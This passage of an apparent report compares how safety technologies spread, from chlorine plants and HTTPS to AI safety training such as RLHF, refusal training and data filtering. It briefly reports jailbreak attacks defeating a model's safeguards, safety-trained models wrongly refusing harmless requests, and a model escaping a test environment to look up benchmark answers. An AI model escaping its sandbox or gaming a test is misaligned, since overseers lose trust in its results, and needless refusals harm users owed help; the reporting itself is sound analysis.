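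The disruption of converting seems to have put companies off. Plants that shared a site with a paper mill or plastics factory were much less likely to convert. Stopping chlorine production there can interrupt the other business, and bringing in chlorine from elsewhere is dangerous. Plants were also less likely to convert when chlorine was expensive. A 10% rise in its price reduced the yearly chance of converting from 1.28% to about 1%, which Snyder and colleagues attribute to the higher cost of stopping production.

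A company building a new plant doesn't have this problem, because it has to buy one kind of cell or the other. Suppose membrane cells cost 50, mercury cells cost 45, and the membrane cells save 2.5 a year in energy. The company recovers the extra 5 in two years. A company with a working mercury plant has to spend the full 50 to switch. If it also loses 10 in sales during the changeover, it needs 24 years to recover the total.

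AI developers can change a training method with each new model, so they are usually closer to the first company, unless a method requires them to rebuild their computing systems.

### Closures and bans

Regulation changed the American chlorine industry by closing plants. Snyder and colleagues studied 55 plants, 21 of which closed. The plants most affected made chlorine for products that faced new restrictions. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international agreement, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of which contain chlorine. In 1998, the United States also finalized tighter limits on chlorine compounds from paper mills.

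A typical plant had a 2.1% chance of closing in a given year. The paper rules raised that chance by about 11 percentage points, and the Montreal Protocol raised it by about 15. These estimates are less reliable than their size suggests because they lost statistical significance when the researchers changed their assumptions about how the risk of closure varies with a plant's age or over time.

Most of the plants that closed had older cells, so the closures raised the share of capacity with membrane cells. Measured by number of plants, closures contributed more to the shift than conversions, and new plants contributed least. But closures can't explain most of the rise in the membrane cells' share. If 1 plant in 100 has membrane cells and half of the other 99 close, the share rises only to about 2%. For the share to reach 20%, companies also had to install membrane cells at existing or new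 plants.

Producers switched to membrane cells faster in Japan, which banned mercury cells, than in the United States, which tightened its limits on mercury. According to GlobalSpec, the Japanese government imposed the ban after the mercury poisoning at Minamata Bay, and many Japanese producers converted to membrane cells in the early 1980s. American producers could buy membrane cells too. The two countries may also have differed in electricity prices and the age of their plants, so we can't credit the ban with the whole difference.

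European producers also kept mercury cells for a long time. Brinkmann and colleagues used energy data from 34 mercury plants and 40 membrane plants for the years around 2008. Some companies had evidently not replaced their mercury cells despite an energy saving of about 15%, and Europe later set a deadline of December 2017 for phasing the cells out.

### Catalytic converters and electronic engines

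Emission controls on cars, by contrast, at first made the cars perform worse, so g in the threshold rule was negative. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits that no existing technology could meet and left carmakers to decide how to meet them. *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985) estimated the dollar value of the lost "drivability". For the first standards of the 1970s, this loss exceeded the cost of the control equipment and the cost of the extra fuel.

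Engineers had trouble because the pollutants required opposite solutions. A hotter engine burns its fuel more completely and releases less unburned gasoline, but it also produces more nitrogen oxides. Carmakers first added devices to catch, reburn or chemically change the gases (Johnson, 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). One device lowered the engine's temperature only once the engine was hot, so it needed a temperature sensor.

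The catalytic converter avoided part of the conflict by treating the exhaust after it left the engine. The three-way version turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water, and nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. It works properly only if the exhaust from the engine is consistent. That required more sensors and more precise control, and electronic fuel injection increasingly replaced the carburetor, the older device for mixing fuel with air. The converter also required unleaded gasoline, because lead ruins the catalyst.

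Cars became better to drive as these technologies improved. Bresnahan and Yao found that by the early 1980s, the newer standards added much less cost than people had believed. Computer control also made cars more reliable, which Johnson describes as a largely unexpected by-product.

The catalytic converter itself was a stand-alone method rather than a bundled one, because the benefits to drivers came mostly from the electronics. A car with electronic fuel control but no converter would be cheaper than the same car with one, and no worse to drive. Johnson notes that the technologies for cutting nitrogen oxides all sacrificed some performance or fuel economy, and some carmakers later cheated to avoid this, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

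The mandate probably explains nearly all converter adoption. A driver who bought a converter would pay for it but receive only a tiny share of the benefit from cleaner air, so few had a reason to buy one voluntarily. Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that an individual buyer "will not voluntarily pay extra" for emission control. A year earlier, Chrysler's director of emission control had said the job was done and warned that further cuts would be expensive. Johnson thinks it unlikely that carmakers would have started to deal with air pollution without regulation. No group of similar American cars was exempt from the rules, so nobody can measure the mandate's effect directly.

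The mandate explains less of the spread of electronic fuel control. Carmakers began using it in the late 1960s, before the 1970 law, and federal fuel-economy standards later gave them another reason to control combustion precisely. Emission limits probably made it spread sooner, since the converter depended on it, but it is hard to say how much sooner.

Bundled methods can be hard to identify in advance. An engineer judging emission controls in 1972 would have seen equipment that wasted fuel and annoyed drivers. The better technology came after a decade in which legal emission limits forced carmakers to keep working on the problem, even while the controls were unattractive to buyers.

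### The energy-efficiency gap

The slow spread of membrane cells and good kiln practices is part of a wider pattern. Since the 1970s, researchers have noticed that firms and households are slow to adopt energy-saving technology that appears to pay for itself, which economists call the *energy-efficiency gap*. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2002) discuss several possible causes in *Environmental Policy and Technological Change*.

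People may simply not know about the technology, or may not trust claims about it. One standard model, which produces the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, treats adoption like an infection that passes from users to non-users:

df/dt = βf(1 − f)

Here f is the share of possible users who have adopted, and β measures how readily the technology spreads from one user to another. If β is 0.5 a year, adoption grows by 4.5 percentage points a year when 10% have adopted and by 12.5 points a year when half have. A more profitable technology should have a higher β, but it still starts slowly because there are few users to learn from at first. The comparison owners who sent staff to trained kilns learned in roughly this way, and the trial supplied the first users.

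The savings from a technology may also go to someone other than the buyer. A landlord who buys an efficient boiler gets none of the savings if the tenants pay for heating. Some firms can't borrow the money to buy the technology, or find it cheaper to let someone else try it first.

Jaffe and colleagues point out that these obstacles, like a manager's present bias, can remain when a technology becomes more profitable. Doubling the boiler's savings won't persuade a landlord who receives none of them, but a bank loan or a different lease might.

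Even firms that receive good information turn down many projects. Anderson and Newell (2004) found that managers at American factories that had received government energy audits rejected about half of the recommended projects, including many with short payback times. Requiring a long-lasting project to pay for itself within 18 months means requiring a return of about 67% a year. Few firms could earn that much elsewhere, so either the managers were making a mistake or the projects were worse than they looked.

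Workers can also block a method that would benefit their employer. Atkin and colleagues (2017) studied soccer-ball makers in Pakistan, where a new cutting technique reduced waste. Many cutters resisted it. They were paid per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the technique slowed them down at first. Brooks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that paying workers to adopt an improved practice can have a large effect.

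In the kiln trial, the researchers advised owners to reward workers but didn't themselves pay the workers. Owners reported no increase in rewards, so the trial doesn't show that rewards fail. Kiln owners may also have needed their workers' goodwill less than the soccer-ball makers did, because many kiln workers found it hard to leave.

### Why refusing can be reasonable

Many economists reply that a project can look more profitable to an engineer than it is to the firm. The engineer's estimate usually covers the price of the equipment and the energy it should save, but it may leave out lost production, managers' time, staff training and the risk of lower quality. It may also overstate the savings, because equipment often performs worse in a busy factory than in a test.

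Suppose an auditor recommends a machine that costs 10 and should save 5 a year, so that it pays for itself in two years. Installing it stops production for a few days, which costs the firm 6, and takes up managers' time worth 2. The machine then saves only 3 a year. The total cost is 18, and the firm needs six years to recover it. A manager who rejects the recommendation may know more about the factory than the auditor does.

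The chlorine plants fit this explanation well because they had to stop production to convert. Firms also differ, as in the earlier example of waste heat, so a technology that is profitable at one factory can lose money at another.

Hidden costs are a weaker explanation in the case of the kilns. The researchers measured fuel use at working kilns instead of using an engineer's forecast, and found no increase in owners' other costs. All the owners in the comparison group who adopted the method in the first season kept using it in the second, after they'd had time to discover any drawbacks. Most owners who weren't using the method before the trial were probably missing a real profit.

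About a quarter of the trained owners hadn't adopted the method after two seasons. Some may have had problems that don't show up in the averages, such as a crew that kept going back to the old way of feeding coal. A larger saving might have persuaded these owners to keep trying, but it wouldn't have affected owners who had never heard of the method.

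## Internet and software security: protections with and without a speed gain

A company can add a software protection to thousands of servers without stopping work, whereas a chlorine plant must stop work to replace its cells. The company can also quickly measure how the protection affects *latency*, the time a computer system takes to answer a request. Both points apply to many AI safety methods, so software security may be a closer precedent for AI than pollution control.

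### When encryption slowed the web down

HTTPS is the version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, that is encrypted with another protocol, TLS. It stops anyone between a visitor and a website from reading or altering their messages. A browser and a server need one round trip of messages to make contact before the browser can request a page. Older versions of TLS usually added two more, to agree on an encryption method, check the site's identity and set up keys. If each round trip takes 100 milliseconds, an unencrypted page starts to arrive after 200 milliseconds and an encrypted one after 400.

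Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS*, loaded 500 popular websites 20 times each with and without encryption. Encryption added more than half a second to the load time of about 90% of the sites on a 3G mobile connection and 40% on fiber. Site owners also needed a certificate proving their identity, which could cost up to $1,999 a year.

HTTPS was spreading anyway. Naylor and colleagues monitored about 25,000 European households and found that 44.3% of their web connections used HTTPS in September 2014, more than twice the share two years earlier. A few large companies caused much of the growth. Facebook encrypted all its users' connections by default in 2013, and YouTube began encrypting video in 2014. Public concern about privacy probably influenced them, and encryption required little of a large company's computing power. Google's Gmail team reported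 that it took less than 1% of its servers' processing power.

### HTTP/2 as a reward for encrypting

HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP published in 2015, lets a browser fetch many parts of a page over one connection, which reduces delays from setting up connections. A Mozilla engineer quoted in KeyCDN's *HTTP/2 Statistics* found that the share of connections carrying only a single request fell from 74% to 25%.

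The HTTP/2 standard didn't require encryption, but browser makers did. According to the chairman of the group that wrote the standard, quoted in JA's *HTTP/2* (2015), the makers of Firefox and Chrome had said they would support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections (TLS). The developer behind daniel.haxx.se found that he had to set up HTTPS before he could offer his guide to HTTP/2 over HTTP/2. Van Kesteren argued on a web standards mailing list in 2014 that HTTP/2 made the old complaint about HTTPS latency false.

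Encryption itself had not become faster. An unencrypted site using HTTP/2 would have been at least as fast, so HTTPS was still a stand-alone method when compared with the nearest version without the safety feature. Browser makers turned it into a bundled method by supporting HTTP/2 only on encrypted sites.

The speed of HTTP/2 probably didn't persuade most site owners to encrypt. HTTP Archive, which regularly surveys the web, found that about 65% of encrypted home pages used HTTP/2 in 2020. Its speed can't have been much of a reason for the owners of the other third to encrypt, since they weren't using it.

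Several other things changed while HTTPS was spreading. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, found that the number of top websites using it by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. They also list efforts to promote it:

- Let's Encrypt gave certificates away and automated the process of getting them. It had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.
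- Google gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search rankings.
- Chrome and Firefox began warning users in early 2017 about entering passwords or card numbers on unencrypted sites.
- The White House required federal websites to use HTTPS. According to 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), the government then overtook the private sector.

Some companies also found private gains they hadn't expected. YouTube reported that HTTPS nearly eliminated many kinds of streaming error (Helme, *The encrypted web is coming*). The news site CNET had feared that encryption would hurt its speed, search traffic and advertising prices, but all three improved, according to Justia (2017).

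Differences between hosting companies are more informative than the overall trend, because browsers offered HTTP/2 to encrypted sites wherever they were hosted. For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), Mirian, Thompson and colleagues studied a million popular sites in August 2017. Outside the top 10,000 sites, HTTPS support was 80.6% on Cloudflare, 23.8% on GoDaddy and 25.4% among sites that ran their own servers. Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors, turned HTTPS on automatically for free. GoDaddy charged extra for it on some plans and left it out of its cheapest one.

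Cloudflare's customers may already have cared more about security, so the gap may overstate the effect of its default setting. But Mirian and colleagues found that a site's age and server software were weak predictors of whether it used HTTPS, so cost and convenience are the most plausible explanations.

### TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, made encrypted connections faster to set up. Under earlier versions, the browser and server first agreed on a method and then exchanged keys. TLS 1.3 allows fewer methods, so the browser can guess which one the server will accept and send its part of the key immediately. This saves a round trip, so in the earlier example an encrypted page starts to arrive after 300 milliseconds instead of 400, though an unencrypted one still takes only 200. Removing weak methods also made the protocol safer. TLS 1.3 was therefore a bundled method for anyone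 who already encrypted, and it reduced the tax for everyone else.

In *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web*, Holz, Hiller and colleagues (2020) found TLS 1.3 in about 20% of the connections they observed 15 months after the standard was published. TLS 1.2 had taken more than five years to become widely used, and did so only after severe attacks on earlier versions. The comparison is close to ideal because the two protocols do the same job for the same users, and only TLS 1.3 saved a round trip.

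But the companies running the web had also changed, and Holz and colleagues attribute the fast spread of TLS 1.3 to a handful of very large ones. Facebook controlled both its apps and its servers, and more than half of its traffic used TLS 1.3 by the time the standard came out. Cloudflare enabled it for customers as early as 2016. Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba could have saved the same round trip, but their cloud services still didn't support TLS 1.3 in late 2019.

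Speed may still have influenced the companies that moved first. Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019), in *The Era of TLS 1.3*, report that Google, Facebook and Mozilla drove the protocol's development because they wanted better security and faster access to their services. If so, only a few companies had to value the speed gain, and they then made the change for millions of sites.

### DNSSEC

The domain name system translates a name like example.com into the numerical address of a server. An attacker who tampers with the answer can send visitors to a fake site. DNSSEC prevents this by adding digital signatures that prove the answer is genuine, but it doesn't make a site load faster.

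According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), after 20 years of promotion, 36% of lookups were checked for signatures in 2025, but only 7% of domains were properly signed. CircleID's explanation is that checking depends largely on which lookup service an internet provider uses, while each domain's owner decides whether to sign it. Neither checking nor signing gives users extra speed, but the protection has spread further where a few companies make the decision.

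Signing has also been difficult and risky. Domain owners often have to copy information about the signing key by hand between the company that runs the domain's records and the one that registered its name. If they make a mistake, visitors whose lookup service checks signatures can't reach the site, sometimes until old records expire. APNIC reports that the risk of a long outage has deterred cautious operators. Because DNSSEC could make many owners' sites less reliable, it is a poor example of a protection that merely offers no performance gain.

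Adoption of DNSSEC also varies widely among domains, even though it gives none of them a speed gain. APNIC Labs cites signing rates from 0% to 60% across top-level domains, which are groups of domains that share an ending such as .com. Several national registries, including those for .ch and .cz, have automated much of the process. The .com registry needs approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, before it can do the same. If signing rose sharply after .com automated the process, that would be good evidence that difficulty had held DNSSEC back more than the lack of a speed gain.

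### Exceptions in both directions

The security researcher Scott Helme has tracked a million popular websites for about a decade. For *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026), his crawler reached 819,002 of them on a single day. About 80% of those redirected visitors to HTTPS, up from under 7% in 2015. The crawl also checked the same sites for several other protections, so their adoption rates can be compared. The percentages below are Helme's counts divided by the number of sites that responded.

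| Protection | Saves time? | Who usually turns it on | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | No | Certificate issuer | 80% |
| TLS 1.3 | Yes | Hosting company or server operator | 70% |
| Post-quantum key exchange | No | Hosting company | 44% |
| OCSP stapling | Yes | Hosting company or server operator | 26% |
| Content Security Policy | No | Site owner | 21% |
| DNSSEC | No | Site owner | 9% |

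Post-quantum key exchange is the clearest case of a protection that spread fast without a performance gain. It stops an attacker who records encrypted traffic now from decrypting it later with a quantum computer. The common version adds a second calculation to the existing one, so it can't save time. Helme describes it as a research curiosity only a couple of years before it reached 44% of sites. It spread because Cloudflare and Google turned it on by default, so most site owners didn't have to do anything.

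Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that people can spot fraudulent ones. Issuers embed the proof of logging in the certificate, so Certificate Transparency also spread without any work by site owners. A Content Security Policy tells the browser which scripts a page may run, and someone has to write it to suit the site. Nearly half of existing policies contain a setting that seriously weakens them, so the 21% figure overstates the protection.

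*OCSP stapling* is a bundled method whose adoption stalled. A browser may check with the issuer whether a site's certificate has been canceled, which takes a separate round trip. With stapling, the site's server supplies the answer instead. Only about a quarter of sites use it, and Helme expects it to fade as certificates expire sooner and cancellation matters less. He also doubts that many browsers still make this check, in which case stapling saves little time.

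SPDY, the faster protocol that HTTP/2 was based on, also used encryption but spread slowly at first. Naylor and colleagues found that in 2014, 55% of browsers offered SPDY but only 5.5% of connections used it, because few services besides Google and Facebook supported it. HTTP/2 reached about 70% of the sites in Helme's crawl, so a lack of speed probably doesn't explain SPDY's slow spread.

Adoption of these six protections was more closely associated with who had to act than with whether the protection saved time. Six cases of different ages can't settle the question, but they suggest that a stand-alone method can spread quickly if it is cheap and a few large companies can turn it on for everyone. AI developers have similar control over their own models, but they may still hesitate to use a method that slows the product down, since a slowdown is harder to accept than the lack of a speed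 gain.

The next step in post-quantum security will test this. Websites also need new certificates that a quantum computer can't forge, and these are harder to introduce. Public websites may each have to manage four or five certificates instead of one or two, according to Feisty Duck's *The State of Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt*, Gabbitas (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt has chosen a design meant to preserve speed.

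### Rust in Android

Programming languages offer a different kind of private gain. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers often use such errors to take control of a device. The language Rust prevents most of these errors, usually by rejecting the faulty code before it runs. Google began using Rust in Android, its phone operating system, for security reasons.

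Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Rust can't explain all of this decline, because Google added very little Rust code before 2023. A more direct comparison comes from Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, Google's own report on the change:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 0.2, against about 1,000 for C and C++ |
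| Reversals of medium and large changes | About 4 times less frequent |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Revisions per change of similar size | About 20% fewer |

The vulnerability figure for Rust is based on about five million lines of code with one flaw, which Google fixed before release. With only one case, the exact ratio means little. But even if Google later found four more flaws in the same code, the rate would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

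Google gains privately from improvements in the other three measures, because it pays for the engineers' time. It gains even if no attacker ever targets the code. A reversal, or rollback, undoes a change that caused trouble after engineers had accepted it. Someone then has to find the fault, rewrite the code and get it reviewed again, and other teams may have to wait. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, and each reversal takes three days of work. Cutting reversals from 4% to 1% of changes would save 90 working days a month. If the average review also fell from four hours to three, the team would spend 1,000 fewer hours a month waiting for reviews.

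Vander Stoep tried to make the comparison fair by matching changes of similar size and including only Android platform developers, many of whom use both languages. But Google didn't assign languages to projects at random, so Rust may have gone to newer components that were easier to change, or to more enthusiastic engineers. Vander Stoep suspects that growing experience with Rust explains much of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024, so a company that had just switched might gain less.

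Vander Stoep calls the productivity gain the biggest surprise, so it can't explain why Google first chose Rust either. It may have helped Rust spread afterwards. Google's engineers reported in a 2022 survey that Rust was easier to review, and net additions of Rust code grew from very little that year to slightly more than those of C++ in 2025. Over the same period, the engineers gained experience with Rust and Android's support for it matured, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the productivity gain. The figures also cover only Google, which could choose a language for its own engineers, so they don't show whether the gain would lead other companies to adopt Rust.

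## AI safety methods applied in training: their cost and their adoption

AI developers can build a safety method into training without requiring anything of customers. Training has two main phases. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In *post-training*, developers use smaller sets of examples and rewards to shape how it answers. Researchers have measured how much several safety methods in each phase reduce a model's ability, but they know much less about why developers adopt these methods.

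### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs to post-training. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

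If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. The developer then adjusts the main model to maximize

average score − β × distance from the original model

Training can include a penalty, weighted by β, for moving the model away from its original version. A large β protects the abilities the model already had but lets training change its behavior less. Young derives B, the limit on how far training can move a model, from this penalty.

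Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

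*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that the effect of RLHF on performance depended on model size. After RLHF, small models scored worse on many standard tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better on tests without worked examples and about the same on tests with them.

Larger models also lost performance in some cases. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was *model merging*, which averages the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, but a slight loss remained.

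RLHF is now one of several training steps. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, leading developers commonly train models on tasks with checkable answers and on written principles. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task at once, according to its launch post.

### Did RLHF spread because it improved products?

The size of the improvement makes it plausible that RLHF spread because it made products better. If raters prefer a model trained with RLHF to one without it that has over a hundred times as many parameters, a developer that skips RLHF will be selling a visibly worse chatbot. Managers can also see this gain immediately, unlike the benefit of preventing an accident. But so many developers adopted RLHF that there is no good comparison group, and none of them could have chosen an equally safe method that didn't improve the product.

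RLHF also combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness, and a developer can separate the two. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness when judging training examples. Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and found that models trained only to be helpful were easier to provoke into harmful answers.

Post-training recipes still keep safety examples separate from other training data. *Alignment Pretraining* closely follows the recipe for OLMo 3, an openly documented model, in its experiments. The recipe starts with 2.15 million sample conversations, of which about 150,000 (7%) concern safety. It then uses 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, of which 26,000 (about 10%) concern safety. A developer could delete the safety examples and keep the rest.

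The product gain therefore explains why developers train models to be helpful, but not why they also train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, since those refusals mostly protect third parties. Other harmlessness training makes models easier to sell, because companies don't want the chatbots on their websites to insult customers. Fear of scandal or regulation may explain the rest.

A developer can also adopt safety training without making its model much safer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its R1 model for helpfulness and harmlessness in a final stage. Outside researchers later reported that their automated attacks got past R1's safeguards every time. One set of attacks on one model is weak evidence that DeepSeek neglected safety, but R1 would count as a success in a survey that recorded only whether developers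 used safety training.

### Safety training for reasoning models

R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out its thinking step by step before it answers. Developers train such models on mathematics, science and programming problems, and this can undo earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary one. They tested each version on three sets of reasoning problems and 1,000 harmful questions.

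| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

To restore safety, Huang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions, using two alternative sets of suitable responses. One set gave a short, fixed line of thought and then a refusal. The other, called SafeChain, included long reasoning before each answer. Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but also erased all the model's gains from reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the model's reasoning score by only 7 points.

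Training on eight chips took 10 minutes with short refusals and 15 minutes with SafeChain. In Leike's terms, the development tax was tiny and the performance tax was large.

Results for two other reasoning models were less consistent. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on a hard science test by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO, the other model, lost 8 points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

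These losses probably overstate what a careful developer would face. Huang and colleagues used only harmful questions in the safety stage, while a developer can mix in ordinary problems to help preserve the model's reasoning. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, and DeepSeek described its own safety stage as refining R1's reasoning. Huang and colleagues' measure of harm is also broad. One of their examples of a harmful request, a question asking for a Spanish swear word, would do little harm if answered.

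### Methods that shrink the loss

Researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax by using better safety examples and changing the training algorithm. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts. One selects high-quality examples from an existing reasoning model. Another freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, so that safety training can change only the others.

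Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead correct each training step. They calculate the change in parameters that would most improve safety, g_s, and the one that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety step that works against reasoning:

corrected step = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4). The product g_s · g_r is −3, so the formula removes the part of g_s that opposes g_r, leaving (0, 4). The corrected safety step is 80% as long as the original and no longer works against reasoning. If g_s were (3, 4), it would help both safety and reasoning, and the formula would not change it. The correction protects reasoning exactly only when steps are very small, so larger steps can still harm it somewhat.

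For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The latter average rose slightly for a smaller model and a larger one. On one of the two programming tests, however, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss that could matter to customers but is hidden in the average.

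Part of the good result comes from the ordinary problems that Sun and colleagues included alongside the safety training. When they kept those problems but left out the correction, the model lost another 2.5 points on a mathematics test and 1.2 on the programming test. Their main comparison is with the original model, which had no extra training on ordinary problems. A better comparison, for the reason the forum commenter gave about RLHF, would be with a model trained on the same problems without the safety training, which might have scored higher than both the original and the safety-trained model.

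The method also made the model wrongly refuse more harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. After training, it refused 22% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, up from under 5%. When the training left out examples of answering such requests, it refused 48%. Test designers chose these requests to be confusing, so ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, but would still notice them sooner than a small drop in a mathematics score.

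Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model, using 1,024 chips. The team includes a researcher at Alibaba, a large Chinese developer, so people in industry know about the method, but that isn't evidence that any company uses it in a product.

### How much of the tax is avoidable

Young's geometric model offers one reason why such corrections work. If τ is the tax rate, meaning the overlap between the safety direction and the model's capabilities, the most safety that training can add without changing any capability is

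B√(1 − τ)

With a tax rate of 25%, a developer could get 87% of the maximum safety improvement without losing any capability. Developers lose capability mainly by pursuing the remaining 13%, or by training in a way that ignores the conflict between safety and capability.

Young also divides the tax rate into two parts. One part comes from real connections between safety and a capability, such as chemistry knowledge that helps with both medicines and poisons. The other arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space, so some overlap by accident. In the simplest case,

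τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d

Here τ₀ is the part of the tax rate that comes from real connections, m is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety, and d is the width of the model's internal representation. If τ₀ is 0.09, m is 40 and d is 4,000, the tax rate is 10%. Doubling the width lowers it to 9.5%, and further growth can't take it below 9%. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width, the accidental part doesn't shrink.

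This might help explain why Bai and colleagues found a tax in small models but not in large ones. But Young says the links to earlier experiments were drawn after the fact, and other theories of the trade-off would fit those experiments equally well. A better test would be to measure the tax on each task in models of different sizes. Developers could then expect larger models to reduce the tax on tasks where it falls with size, but would have to change the training objective to reduce it on the others.

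Removing the performance penalty from refusal training lowers c in the threshold rule, which makes adoption easier. Refusal training still isn't a bundled method, though, because a developer needs some other reason to want the refusals.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo their safety training.

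*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first searched the pretraining text for terms linked to biological threats, and about 92% of documents contained too few of them to need further review. In one version of the filter, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. A stricter version removed everything the search had flagged.

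The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words). That is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards could withstand.

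A filtered model can still use a dangerous fact supplied in its prompt, for example by a search engine. *Circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful material breaks down, helped with that problem. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise, so their results don't show how much harder filtering would make it to build a weapon.

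Training data has to be filtered before or during pretraining. The filter itself costs little, but a developer with a finished model would have to pay for pretraining again to apply it, much as a chlorine maker with working mercury cells would have to pay to replace them to stop using mercury.

For the developer, filtering is a stand-alone method, and it can make a model less useful to biologists. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could recover some of that usefulness by giving trusted customers a model with access to a database of the withheld material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

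By the time of O'Brien and colleagues' study, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. This suggests that a stand-alone method can spread if it is cheap enough. But the researchers note that none of the developers gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. A company could truthfully say that it filters whether it removed a few thousand documents or a tenth of its data.

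### Moonshot's decision to give up hacking ability

Moonshot published more detail about Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as post-training expanded. It traced the improvement to security material in a late stage of pretraining and security tasks in post-training. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

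Moonshot then asked the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and gave it three attempts at each task. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

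Moonshot gave up a commercially valuable ability, since a model that can exploit flaws can also help a software company find them before attackers do. Its stated reason was the risk to others. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not cite better performance or lower cost as a reason for the removals.

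Moonshot was also under pressure. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits in tests by the American and British governments. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the new model's release. The proposal came too late to affect the model's training, though Moonshot may have expected it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from concern about misuse and how much from fear of regulators.

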